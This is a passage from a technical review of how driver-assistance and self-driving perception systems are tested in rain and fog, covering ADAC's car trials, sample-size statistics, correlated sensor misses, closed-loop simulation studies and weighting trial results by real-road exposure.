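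Each case also had very few runs. At 95 per cent confidence, two successes in two runs are compatible with a miss rate as high as 78 per cent, and two failures with one as low as 22 per cent. If ADAC scored each case by the majority, a car that succeeded in 70 per cent of runs in every kind of weather would average 78 per cent, because stopping after two matching runs gives the same verdict as best of three.

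The press reports do not give the number of cases. If there were 12 (an invented number), each would be worth about 8 points, and the 4 points between the Mercedes and the Nio would be half a case. The gap between the Mercedes and the BYD is harder to attribute to luck. If one car passed 11 of the 12 cases and the other passed 5, there would be a less than 3 per cent chance of a gap at least that large between two equally good cars. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these two cars differed in the hall, but little evidence for the order of the cars with similar scores.

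### Whether the Mercedes stopped braking or braked for nothing

The press reported the Mercedes's one conspicuous failure in two incompatible ways. Auto-Medienportal reported that the car detected the crossing pedestrian and began to brake, but soon stopped braking for no apparent reason. Vezess, a Hungarian motoring site, reported that the car made an emergency stop for an obstacle that did not exist. The difference matters because the first account describes a failure to stop for a detected pedestrian, while the second describes a false alarm.

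The evidence favours the first version. Kurier's *Tesla, BYD oder Mercedes*, an Austrian newspaper report, has almost the same wording as Auto-Medienportal, so both probably took it from an ADAC text and should count as one source. The Czech news site Aktuálně.cz, which quotes ADAC's spokesman, also reports that the car started braking and then stopped braking. Origo adds that the car ran over the dummy, and Interia reports that the failure happened in light fog with rain.

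The other version may have arisen in retelling. *В каких автомобилях системы безопасности не работают в дождь и туман*, a Ukrainian report from 24tv.ua, says the Mercedes recognised a pedestrian and then stopped abruptly for no apparent reason. A small slip could turn "stopped braking" into "stopped", and a reader could then easily infer a phantom obstacle. Both of ADAC's scenarios contained a real obstacle, so the trial was poorly suited to measuring false alarms.

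If Interia reported the weather correctly, the Mercedes stopped for obstacles in dense fog but failed once in lighter fog. That would not fit a curve in which misses decline smoothly as fog thins. The rain may have mattered, or the fault may have been unrelated to the weather. One failure is also weak evidence of how often the fault occurs. In 30 runs (again an invented number), it would be compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.1 to 17 per cent.

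### Why six cars cannot rank sensor types

The Nio was the only car with lidar, and it failed in dense fog. The two cars that relied on cameras alone scored 78 and 77 per cent. The Mercedes, the VW and the BYD all had a camera and a radar, and they scored 92, 65 and 38 per cent, which included both the best and the worst result of the six cars. Because cars with the same combination of sensors differed this much, the results don't show that lidar is of little use in fog or that cars can do without radar.

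In rain and fog, the three cars with camera and radar average 65 per cent, and the two camera-only cars average 77.5. Radar is an unlikely cause of the lower average, since fog hardly weakens it. More likely, the cars differ in software, in the quality and position of their sensors, and in how readily they brake.

The reports don't establish that the Nio's lidar lost the signal. By the lidar formula, a lidar that can just detect a dummy at 100 metres in clear air could detect it at about 13 metres in fog with a visibility of 20 metres, which would be enough at 30 km/h. With a visibility of 10 metres, its range would drop to about 8 metres, which would not be enough. The reported visibility, "under 20 metres", is consistent with both cases. Echoes from nearby droplets could also have interfered with the software's detection before the dummy's own echo was lost.

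The Nio also had a radar. If the radar received an echo from the dummy, the software did not act on it in time. Some systems brake only when a second sensor confirms the object. This prevents false alarms in clear air but can also prevent braking when fog blocks the second sensor. ADAC's results are consistent with the Nio working this way, but the trial did not test for it.

A list of a car's sensors does not show which ones its braking system uses. Euro NCAP stated that the lidar on the Volvo EX90 played no part in the safety performance it had assessed, but it describes the Nio EL6's camera, radar and lidar as working together to avoid or soften collisions. Euro NCAP found the Nio's braking for other cars effective in its standard tests, in clear air, but the car failed in dense fog.

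To measure what one sensor contributes, testers would have to change only that sensor. With the developer's help, they could replay the recorded runs through two versions of the software, one trained with lidar data and one without. Unplugging the lidar is a poor substitute because the car may respond to the fault by switching off its emergency braking.

ADAC's later trial of reflective clothing again included the Mercedes CLA, the Tesla Model Y and the BYD Seal. In the dark but without rain or fog, the BYD braked for ADAC's adult and child dummies when they wore no reflective clothing. This suggests that weather, rather than an inability to recognise a dummy, caused much of its failure in April. The comparison is loose because the BYDs in the two trials may have had different software and ADAC did not publish the later trial's speeds.

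### Detectors tested on recorded images

A trial of whole cars gives one outcome per run, which depends on both detection and braking. Researchers who record the sensor data can run several detectors on the same images, which makes it easier to tell whether the software is at fault. Fadl and colleagues built their MuFoRa dataset in CARISSMA's hall for such comparisons. A researcher might compare YOLO11, a fast detector that finds all objects in one pass over the image, with DETR, which uses a transformer, a network that relates every part of an image to every other part.

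The dataset's 29,404 images come from only ten fillings of the hall and were recorded at nearly five a second, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. If two detectors' results differ by a few percentage points on these images, their ranking might reverse in another hall.

In simulation, Panwar and colleagues found that training on foggy images restored most of the performance that a detector trained on clear images had lost in dense fog. Driving one finished car through a test hall could not have shown this. Differences in training may also explain why ADAC found large differences between cars with the same sensor types. Some manufacturers may have trained their detectors on far more foggy images than others, but carmakers have not published the data needed to confirm this.

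Tests on recordings cannot reproduce a failure like the Mercedes's, in which the car had already detected the dummy.

### Earlier trials

Trials from before 2025 used older software, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often current cars fail. Their designs are still useful because several trials isolated one part of the problem.

In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested the effect of water on the windscreen alone. It fitted four cars from the 2020 model year with a nozzle that sprayed the glass in front of the camera, then drove them towards a stationary vehicle target. The cars hit the target in 17 per cent of runs at 40 km/h and 33 per cent at 56 km/h. No rain fell between the car and the target, so the trial did not include the weakening of light in the air or drops on a radar's cover. The increase with speed is to be expected, because the required detection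 distance grows from about 16 to about 28 metres.

Neumeister and Pape's experiments for the US Federal Highway Administration were closer to real weather, because the cars drove through the spray. The two researchers found large differences between cars, as ADAC did seven years later.

*Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation for Actual Road Driving in Rain and Fog* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2023), a South Korean study, examined only the lidar signal. The tests used square panels, 60 centimetres wide, made of common road-sign materials, in rain of 10 to 40 mm/h and in fog with visibilities of 50 to 150 metres. The number of lidar points on the panels fell least in light rain, more in thin fog, more still in heavy rain and most in thick fog. In heavy rain and thick fog, panels with reflective film kept at least 74 per cent of their points, but the lidar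 failed to detect bare aluminium and steel at 20 to 30 metres.

This contrast shows how strongly the choice of target affects a lidar result. Reflective film sends light straight back to its source, while smooth metal reflects most of it elsewhere unless the panel faces the lidar squarely. A pedestrian's coat reflects light in neither way, so the panel figures cannot be used for pedestrians.

Researchers at Graz University of Technology varied rain and light together. A camera that works in daytime rain and on dry nights may still fail on a wet night, when less light reaches the sensor and drops on the glass scatter light from oncoming headlamps. A trial that changes one condition at a time cannot detect this combined effect. ADAC also tested a combination, low sun behind fog, but the reports give no separate result for it.

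### Results by condition and level of test

The table lists these results alongside those from earlier sections. A dash means that no trial discussed so far gives a clear result.

| Condition | Sensor signal | Detection software | Whole car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Kim and colleagues: fewer lidar points, especially in heavy rain | Hasirlioglu and Riener: false objects and a merged reflection at 100 mm/h | ADAC: the Tesla coped with rain, but the BYD barely reacted in heavy rain |
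| Fog | Kim and colleagues: largest loss of lidar points in thick fog | Panwar and colleagues, simulated: 62% of vehicles found in clear air and 25% in dense fog | ADAC: most cars failed in dense fog, but the Mercedes stopped |
| Water on the windscreen | – | – | AAA: collisions in 17% of runs at 40 km/h and 33% at 56 km/h |
| Darkness, dry | – | Perez and colleagues: camera much worse, radar almost unchanged | IIHS: two of three cars hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs |

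Dense fog reduced performance at all three levels, with different sensors, targets and methods. This is the best-supported finding in the table, but the percentages can't be compared across a row because the size of the loss depends on visibility and distance. Neumeister and Pape also found large differences between cars in water and snow, as did ADAC in rain and fog and IIHS in the dark. A result for one model is therefore poor evidence about another, even when both have the same types of sensor.

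Several of the most striking findings rest on a single trial. Only ADAC has reported a production car stopping reliably in dense fog, and only for one model at 30 km/h. The finding that a lidar-equipped car failed when visibility was below 20 metres also comes from one car, a Nio. Panwar and colleagues' finding that performance recovered after training on foggy images still needs to be tested in real fog, and AAA's collision tests would need repeating with rain in the air and with newer cars.

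## From a missed detection to a missed stop

In ADAC's April trial, the Mercedes hit a dummy that it had reportedly detected. A car may also stop in time even if its detector misses the dummy in many frames of the run. A car's failure rate can therefore be higher or lower than its detector's miss rate.

### How long the misses last

When a detector stops detecting an object, the tracker keeps it for a short time and predicts where it has moved. Suppose a detector misses the dummy in half of all frames, and the tracker drops an object after 20 misses in a row, or 0.8 seconds at 25 frames a second. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing the dummy throughout a given run of 20 frames would be 0.5²⁰, about one in a million.

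In fog they are not independent, because a thick patch or a drop on the windscreen spoils many frames in a row. The simplest way to allow for this is to measure the persistence s, the chance that another miss follows a miss. If q is the share of frames that are misses, the chance that n given frames are all misses is

q·sⁿ⁻¹.

With q = 0.5 and s = 0.95, the chance of 20 misses in a row is 19 per cent. That is about 200,000 times the chance with independent frames, although the detector misses half the frames in both cases.

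Testers can estimate s by counting gaps. If a recording contains 400 missed frames in 25 gaps, 375 of those frames were followed by another miss, so s is about 0.94. Testers should also publish the gap lengths, because the formula assumes that a gap is equally likely to end at any frame. A flickering detector may produce hundreds of one-frame gaps while a drop on the lens produces one three-second gap, and an average would hide the long one.

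The position of a gap also matters, as the comparison of cars A and B showed. Repeating the run at another speed can help identify its cause. A stationary patch of fog hides the dummy over the same stretch of track at any speed. A drop on the windscreen hides it for the same length of time, so a faster car travels farther during the gap.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, describe a tracker that drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, after which five more misses lead to a crash. They put the detector's miss rate at 23 per cent of images and, to be cautious, treat every miss as a crash. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. If each miss had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, it would be 6 per cent. Salvi and colleagues tested the detector on separate photographs,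 so their results cannot show where the true chance lies between these two figures.

*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception software, defines failures as patterns over a whole drive, such as the detector missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of frames. For fog, the definition would also need to include how many of the missed frames are consecutive.

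Even independent misses can delay the first detection. If a tracker accepts a new object only after three detections in a row, a perfect detector needs three frames. A detector that misses half the frames needs 14 on average, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres during the extra frames.

A detection can also mislead the tracker. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) used a search algorithm to find small disturbances that made a lidar-based system fail. In one scene, removing 15 lidar points from a turning car at a single moment reversed its estimated heading. In another, simulated rain made a neighbouring car appear to cut in, which could cause needless braking. With rain of 5 to 15 mm/h, the search found failures in 32 per cent of 123 scenes. Because the algorithm searches for sequences of disturbances that cause failures, real rain would cause failures less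 often than this figure suggests.

An experiment with a real car shows that a detection rate can be a poor predictor of driving failure. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) altered the lidar data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself at 20 km/h past parked cars. On recorded data, the share of normal detections that remained, averaged over several strengths, was 91 per cent with a simplified rain effect, 77 per cent with a simplified fog effect and 74 per cent with random removal of points. On the road, the car failed at all three strengths of both the rain and fog effects but completed the route with the strongest random removal.

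Each strength had only one run, so chance may explain some of the difference. Lambertenghi and colleagues also saw parked cars vanish and reappear between frames, and suggest that these brief gaps kept the planner from settling on a path. In the successful runs, the software still detected at least 94 per cent of vehicles within 5 metres. They do not report this figure for the failed runs.

### When two sensors miss together

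A second sensor can detect an obstacle that the first one misses. If a camera and a radar each miss the dummy in 10 per cent of runs, and their misses are independent, both miss it in only 1 per cent of runs. The table shows an invented trial of 100 runs in which the misses are not independent.

| | Radar detects | Radar misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detects | 86 | 4 |
| Camera misses | 4 | 6 |

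Each sensor misses the obstacle in 10 of 100 runs, and both miss it in 6. Multiplying the separate rates would give a joint miss rate of 1 per cent, one-sixth of the observed rate. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, because a true joint rate of 1 per cent would produce six or more joint misses in only about one such trial in 2,000. The 95 per cent interval for the joint rate runs from about 2 to 13 per cent.

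Two sensors can miss the same obstacle for many reasons. Spray can cover the radar and the windscreen in front of the camera at once, and the software of both sensors may fail to recognise a dummy in an unusual posture. Fog weakens the light that cameras and lidars both rely on, so their misses should coincide more often than those of a camera and a radar. The cause may also be unrelated to weather, as when both of IDIADA's forward-pointing sensors detected crossing cars too late.

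Pooling runs from different weather also raises the joint rate above the product of the separate rates. Suppose each sensor misses 1 per cent of runs in light rain and 19 per cent in heavy rain, independently in both. Over equal numbers of runs, each sensor misses 10 per cent, but both miss 1.8 per cent instead of the 1 per cent expected from multiplying their pooled rates. Testers should therefore compare the joint rate with the product of the separate rates within each weather condition.

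To record joint misses, testers need a separate object list from each sensor, saved before the software combines them and timed by the same clock. Counting each sensor's misses per run is not enough, because two sensors can miss the dummy in the same run but at different moments. For example, if the radar first detects the dummy at 20 metres, just where the camera loses it, both may count as misses at 50 km/h, even though at every moment one or the other detects it. Ruling out joint misses takes as many runs as ruling out any other miss, however well each sensor does alone.

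### Combining sensors without too much needless braking

When the sensors disagree, the software needs a rule for deciding whether to brake. The next table applies four such rules to the same invented trial. It assumes that over 10,000 kilometres without obstacles, the camera alone would cause 20 needless braking events and the radar alone would cause 30, with one event common to both.

| Rule | Misses in 100 runs | Needless braking in 10,000 km |
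|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10 | 20 |
| Radar alone | 10 | 30 |
| Brake if either sensor detects an object | 6 | 49 |
| Brake only if both do | 14 | 1 |

If the two sensors missed obstacles independently, braking whenever either one detected an obstacle would have cut the misses from 10 to 1. Here it cuts them only to 6, and needless braking more than doubles compared with the camera alone. A developer who multiplied the sensors' separate miss rates would greatly overestimate the benefit of this rule.

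These counts give every miss the same weight, and likewise every false alarm. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes measuring their severity. For a miss, it records the hardest braking the car would need once it detected the object. At 50 km/h, with the half-second delay assumed earlier, a car that first detects the dummy at 30 metres must brake at 4.2 metres per second squared. At 20 metres it must brake at 7.4, which is more than the assumed wet road allows. For a false object, the measure adds up the speed the car would lose unnecessarily.

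In newer systems, a trained network often decides how much weight to give each sensor. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the reliability of each small region of the camera image and the lidar data. If mud covers one corner of the lens, the network gives that corner less weight and keeps using the rest of the image. In a simulator, it drove better than the alternatives when the camera, the lidar or both were impaired. The artificial faults included mud, blackouts and blocked lidar sectors, but not fog. Testers cannot calculate such a network's performance from each sensor's misses, so they have to test it with both sensors degraded at once.

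### Slowing down, warning and switching off

A car can make up for a short detection range by driving more slowly. Solving the formula for the required detection distance for speed gives

v = a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t),

where d is now the distance at which the car can detect the obstacle. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car that detects the dummy only from 12 metres can stop for it at speeds up to 34 km/h. At 50 km/h, the same detector would produce a miss.

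When a driving robot holds the car at 50 km/h, the car cannot slow down for fog. Results from such a test are useful for driver assistance, where a human chooses the speed, but they may overstate the failure rate of a self-driving car that would have slowed down. Testers of self-driving cars should add runs in which the car chooses its own speed, and record that speed at each distance from the target.

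To slow down in time, the car has to detect that its sensors have lost range. An empty object list doesn't show this, because the list is empty both when the road is clear and when the detector has missed a pedestrian. The software needs another sign, such as how far ahead it can still detect lane markings. Tao and colleagues' network outputs an uncertainty value that rises when one or both sensors are badly degraded, and a safety controller could use it to reduce speed.

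If the car relies on its driver to brake instead, it has to warn early. A driver who takes two seconds to react at 50 km/h needs about 44 metres to stop, so a warning at 23 metres comes too late, even though automatic braking at that distance would have stopped the car in time. A general warning about poor visibility can come much earlier, but it does not give the pedestrian's position. A car without a driver ready to take over has to slow down or stop by itself.

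The Subaru in ADAC's April trial signalled poor visibility and switched its system off. To compare such a car with one that fails without warning, testers need to count three outcomes. The numbers here are invented.

| Outcome in 100 foggy runs | Car that announces its limits | Silent car |
|---|---|---|
| Stops by itself | 60 | 80 |
| Announces its limits and does not stop | 36 | 0 |
| Fails without any announcement | 4 | 20 |

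The silent car would score higher if testers counted only the stops, but the number of collisions on the road depends on what drivers do. If drivers never react without a warning, the silent car hits 20 obstacles, and the other car hits fewer only if drivers avoid more than 56 per cent of the obstacles after an announcement. If drivers also avoid half the obstacles without any warning, that threshold rises to 78 per cent. A trial with a robot at the wheel cannot measure how often drivers avoid obstacles, with or without a warning, so testers should publish all three counts rather than a single score.

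They also need to count how often a car switches itself off when it could have coped, because a car that did so in every light mist would never fail silently. Salvi and colleagues include such false alarms when they score monitors, programs that predict when a detector is unreliable. Safety gain is the share of images in which the monitor catches a dangerous error, residual hazard is the share in which it misses one, and availability cost is the share in which it raises a false alarm.

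Their results show how hard it is to do well on all three. A neural-network monitor left the smallest residual hazard, 0.09 per cent of images, but raised false alarms on 77 per cent. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor, which uses readable rules, raised false alarms on only 3 per cent but caught none of the dangerous misses, so it was no safer than a monitor that never gave an alarm. They argue that little was left to gain, because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector performed badly.

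A score for cautious driving must also include progress. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) finds that the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a widely used simulator benchmark for end-to-end driving, mostly measures how long a car stands still. Across eight systems, the correlation between comfort and time at a standstill was 0.97. Measuring comfort per distance travelled reduced the correlation to 0.06. A system that stopped in fog and stayed there would score well for comfort under the original measure.

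### Showing that the obstacle caused the braking

When an end-to-end driving system produces no reliable object list, testers can measure when it begins to brake, how close it comes to the obstacle and whether it hits it. Braking alone does not show that the system responded to the obstacle, because it may have slowed for the fog, the wet floor or the wall at the end of the hall.

Matched runs can separate these causes. Testers make each run twice at the same speed and in the same fog, once with the dummy and once without it. They leave the dummy's platform in place for both runs so that only the dummy differs, and they randomize which run comes first.

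Suppose that in 20 invented pairs of runs, the car brakes in time in 16 runs with the dummy and 6 without it. In 11 pairs it brakes in time only with the dummy, in 1 only without it, in 5 both times and in 3 neither time. If the dummy made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, so the car does respond to it. But the dummy accounts for only about 10 of the 16 successes, and without the matched runs testers would have attributed all 16 to it. Testers should also compare clearance with and without the dummy, because a car that passes 1.5 metres from the dummy has not steered around it if it takes the same line when the dummy is absent.

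Matching is easier in a simulator, where testers can repeat the same traffic exactly. *WZPlanner* (2026), a study of driving through roadworks, replays 76 scenarios in clear daylight, at foggy dusk and on a stormy night, and compares systems route by route. The researchers repeat a run if the simulator fails but never exclude one because the car drove badly, a rule that would also suit tests in a hall. Because each weather condition is paired with different lighting, the study cannot separate the effects of fog from those of dusk, or the effects of the storm from those of darkness.

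*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses a simulator's exact knowledge of the traffic to decide when a car needs to brake. It counts how often the car fails to brake when needed, how often it brakes hard unnecessarily, and how many runs have a preventable collision. The tests cover 155 routes, each with three versions of the traffic. A separate program steers and sets the target speed without detecting other road users, so differences in the results come from braking. The paper describes the experiment as a measure of braking behaviour, not of driving safety.

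Testers also need to check that the trained network is controlling the vehicle. *Comfortably Stuck* reports that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace the network's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. A successful or failed manoeuvre could then be wrongly attributed to the network.

### Driving systems that have to live with their own errors

Many studies feed recorded drives to an end-to-end system and check whether its planned path would hit anything. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports that its system's planned paths collide in 0.16 to 0.17 per cent of cases in artificial snow, rain and fog. On a recording, however, a bad plan does not change the next image, which shows what the original driver's car recorded. In a closed-loop test, the system's own steering and braking determine its next view. If it brakes late, the obstacle is closer in the next image and there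 is less room to recover.

In *GSRAIN*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested UniAD, an end-to-end system that plans a path from camera images, in closed-loop simulation. They rebuilt real street scenes as three-dimensional models and added rain. In one scenario, a car cut in 10 metres ahead while both cars travelled at 18 km/h. In the other, UniAD approached a stationary car from 40 metres away at 36 km/h. The table gives the shortest time to collision, which is the time left before impact if neither car changes speed.

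| Rain | Car cutting in | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 s, no collision | 0.25 s, no collision |
| 1.2 mm/h | 0.15 s, no collision | 0.26 s, no collision |
| 8.5 mm/h | Collision | 0.18 s, no collision |
| 12 mm/h | Collision | 0.25 s, no collision |

UniAD came within 0.11 seconds of a collision in clear weather, so any slight disturbance might have been enough to cause the collisions seen in rain. With the stationary car, UniAD reacted later in rain, yet the shortest time to collision was almost the same at 12 mm/h as in the dry. The table reports only one result for each condition, so it is evidence that moderate rain can change the outcome of a close encounter, but it does not give a failure rate.

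For fog, *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) reports larger closed-loop effects. In heavy simulated fog, a camera-only driving network completed 52.4 per cent of its routes in one town and 48.2 per cent in another. With thermal information added to its images, the same network completed 96.5 and 93.8 per cent without retraining, so most of its failures must have come from what the fog hid from the camera. The size of the improvement depends on how realistic the simulated thermal images are, and the researchers have not yet tested the method with real thermal sensors.

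Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested an end-to-end network on their Passat, with real water, mud and sunlight. The network controlled only the steering, and the car kept to 20 km/h. The network made three runs in each of four conditions: raindrops, mud on the windscreen, low sun and a wet road. It completed 1 of the 12 runs at first, and all 12 after further training on artificially altered images.

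Such a large improvement is unlikely to be luck, although 12 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. The researchers trained and tested the network on the same street, in different seasons, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The runs also tested only steering past parked cars, so they do not show whether the network would brake for a pedestrian.

The artificial images were a poor guide to which conditions would cause trouble. Before the extra training, the network completed its route with the strongest artificial raindrops but failed all three runs with real ones. The runs with real drops used a longer route, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers could not test artificial camera fog on the road because their software took about 290 milliseconds to add it to each image, and the limit was 33 milliseconds.

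They also compared the network's steering errors on recorded images with its failures on the road. The correlation was 0.56, so settings with larger errors tended to have more failures. But none of the five settings with the largest errors on the recordings was among the five with the most failures on the road. Testers who used recordings to choose a few conditions for the track would have left out the most dangerous ones.

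Other closed-loop studies use general image noise instead of weather. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests a method that adjusts a network while it drives. The method reduced one system's collision rate from 70 to 40 per cent, but the test had only ten routes, so this is a difference of three routes. Where the researchers tried several settings, they reported the one with the best driving score.

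### When a perception-only trial is enough

Euro NCAP designed some of its robustness layers to test a car's decisions rather than its sensors, for example by changing the target's speed or path. Perez and colleagues found that some of these changes also slightly worsened the camera and radar data. They conclude that perception and control cannot be fully separated. Testers therefore cannot multiply the detection rate for a steadily moving target by the braking logic's success rate with perfect object data to predict what the car will do when the target changes speed. Euro NCAP's ratings avoid this problem because they score the whole car.

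A perception-only trial can still prove a failure. If no sensor detects the target by the required distance, the car cannot stop for it at that speed, whatever its planner does. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes such a case, with a partly hidden stop sign and a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. At the stopping distance of 25.55 metres, the detector's confidence was practically zero, and the required confidence was 0.75. A car that relied on this detector alone would have started braking too late.

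Perception-only trials are also enough to measure how much signal a sensor loses in fog. They are enough to compare two detectors that feed the same tracker and planner, as long as testers compare the lengths of the detection gaps as well as the miss rates.

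## Estimating a road failure rate from trial results

Suppose a trial divides its runs equally among clear weather, light rain, heavy rain and dense fog, and the car misses the dummy in 0.1, 1, 10 and 60 per cent of them respectively (all invented figures). The average miss rate is 18 per cent. On the road, the same car would miss a far smaller share of obstacles, because it would meet most of them in clear weather and very few in dense fog.

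### Weighting each condition by how often it occurs

The exposure weight w_c is the share of real encounters with obstacles that happen under condition c, and m_c is the miss rate under that condition. The miss rate on the road is then

R = Σ w_c·m_c,

where the sum covers all conditions and the weights add up to 1. To estimate missed stops instead of missed detections, testers can use the share of runs in which the car failed to stop as m_c.

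*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a simple image classifier to show how much the weights matter. The classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs would measure an accuracy of 94 per cent, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the true accuracy there is 90.7 per cent. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs in that ratio.

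The formula gives the right answer for the road if three requirements hold:

- The trial included every road condition that matters to the total.
- The testers know the exposure weights.
- Under each condition, the car's miss rate is the same on the road as in the hall, once the testers have described the condition in enough detail.

### When reweighting is justified

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of cases that leaves the relation between case and outcome the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals that see different mixes of patients, although the same symptoms indicate the same disease at each. The tester's problem is closer to the one in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022), which estimates how well a finished model will perform in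 a new population with a different mix of cases.

The usual remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each result by the ratio of its condition's share on the road to its share in the trial. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the underlying assumption to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. If clear weather makes up 90 per cent of road encounters but only 25 per cent of runs, each clear run counts 3.6 times. If dense fog makes up 0.2 per cent of encounters and also 25 per cent of runs, each foggy run counts 0.008 times. This gives the same result as the formula above.

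This method assumes that the relation between condition and outcome stays the same, but it includes no test for when to expect that. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) address this question, which they call transportability, in *External Validity*. In their example, researchers in Los Angeles measure a treatment's effect in each age group and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can estimate the overall effect in New York by weighting each age group's result by its share of New York's population.

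Suppose instead that the researchers recorded only language skill, which changes with age but has no influence on the treatment. The result applies without correction if New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn the language earlier, but it needs correcting if New Yorkers are older. The figures on language skill could be identical in both cases, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ before they can choose a formula.

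Road data that record only the wiper setting raise the same problem. If a fleet's wipers run fast more often than the trial car's did, the fleet may drive through more heavy rain, or its wipers may simply be more sensitive. Only more heavy rain would justify a larger weight. Rain measurements at CARISSMA and PAVIN showed that the setting on a hall's control panel is an equally unreliable label.

### Checking that the trial covered the road's conditions

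Testers can check coverage by taking a random sample of real encounters and checking whether each one matches a condition in the trial. If 12 of 300 encounters happened in falling snow, and the trial had no snow, about 4 per cent of the exposure weight is untested. Even if all 300 match, up to 1 per cent could still be untested, by the arithmetic used earlier for runs without a miss.

The result of this check depends on how finely the testers divide the conditions. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all cases in a class. The class "fog with visibility below 50 metres" is too broad by this rule. On the invented curve fitted earlier, the car misses the dummy in 85 per cent of runs at a visibility of 20 metres and in 13 per cent at 45 metres. If a quarter of the road encounters in this class happen at 20 metres and the rest at 45, the miss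 rate for the class is 31 per cent. A trial conducted entirely at 20 metres would give a rate of 85 per cent.

A weather label also leaves out much that affects detection. For their study of monitors, Salvi and colleagues recorded each image's weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. One of the detector's errors occurred on a motorway in clear weather during the day.

Defining conditions more narrowly makes it more plausible that the miss rate is constant within each one, but it requires more runs. Four kinds of weather, three of lighting, four speeds and five types of obstacle make 240 combinations. Each combination would need 59 runs without a miss to support a miss rate below 5 per cent, or 14,160 runs in total.

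*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the possible inputs into small cells and applies the same weighted sum to them. Its demonstration needed 62,500 cells for only two input variables. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) points out that with real images, most cells would never contain data. Testers can fill gaps between tested conditions with a fitted curve, but the estimate then depends on the curve's shape.

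### Where exposure weights come from

Weights should be based on encounters rather than miles, because a car can miss an obstacle only when it encounters one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly measures reliability as the chance of failure on a randomly occurring demand. For automatic emergency braking, a demand is an encounter with an obstacle that requires braking, and each run with a dummy in the car's path simulates such an encounter.

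Weighting conditions by encounters instead of distance can change the weights considerably. Wiesbrock expects fewer pedestrians on rainy days. Suppose a fleet drives 5 per cent of its distance in rain, and a pedestrian gets in its way once every 1,000 kilometres in dry weather and once every 2,000 in rain. Over a million kilometres, it has 950 encounters in dry weather and 25 in rain. The weight for rain is therefore 2.6 per cent, about half its share of the distance. Queues and broken-down cars may be more common in rain, so vehicles need separate weights from pedestrians.

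Testers can build the weights in stages. Weather records give the share of hours with each condition, traffic counts give the distance driven in those hours, and fleet logs give the number of encounters per kilometre. For example, if dense fog occurs in 0.5 per cent of hours, mostly at night and in the early morning, and traffic in those hours is 40 per cent of its average, then fog accounts for 0.2 per cent of the distance driven. The weather station may not be representative of the roads being driven, because fog can fill a valley a few kilometres away without reaching the station.

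Fleet logs are also biased if they list only the obstacles that the car detected in time. If the car misses 60 per cent of obstacles in dense fog, the log would contain only 40 per cent of the foggy encounters, and a true weight of 0.2 per cent for dense fog would appear as 0.08 per cent. Testers can reduce this bias by also counting obstacles that the car detected late and times when the driver braked or swerved but the car had detected nothing.

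Testers also can't find the weight of a combination of conditions by multiplying their separate shares. If 25 per cent of encounters happen in the dark and 0.2 per cent in dense fog, multiplying gives 0.05 per cent for dense fog in the dark. But if 70 per cent of the foggy encounters happen in the dark, the correct weight is 0.14 per cent, nearly three times as much. In Wiesbrock's method, testers specify the separate shares and the links between them, and software calculates the combined probabilities. He demonstrates it with automatic trains.

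Crash statistics are no substitute for exposure weights. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites the US Federal Highway Administration's estimate that about 21 per cent of crashes are related to weather and road conditions. The share of crashes that happen in rain depends on how often people drive in rain and on how likely they are to crash when they do. A tester who used that share as an exposure weight would count the difficulty of rain twice, once in the weight and once in the miss rate.

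Testers can check the weights by calculating them from two independent sources, or from two different winters, and comparing the resulting values of R. Weights for a foggy river valley will not suit a dry plateau, even if the car and its miss rates are the same.

### Checking that the miss rate holds outside the hall

The most direct test is to repeat the runs in natural rain or fog on a closed road, with the same car, software and dummy. Testers need about 200 independent runs in each place for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent, and they might wait months for enough heavy rain. Comparing the distances at which the car first detects the dummy takes fewer runs. With the standard deviation of 2.5 metres assumed earlier, about 45 runs in each place are enough to detect an average difference of 1.5 metres.

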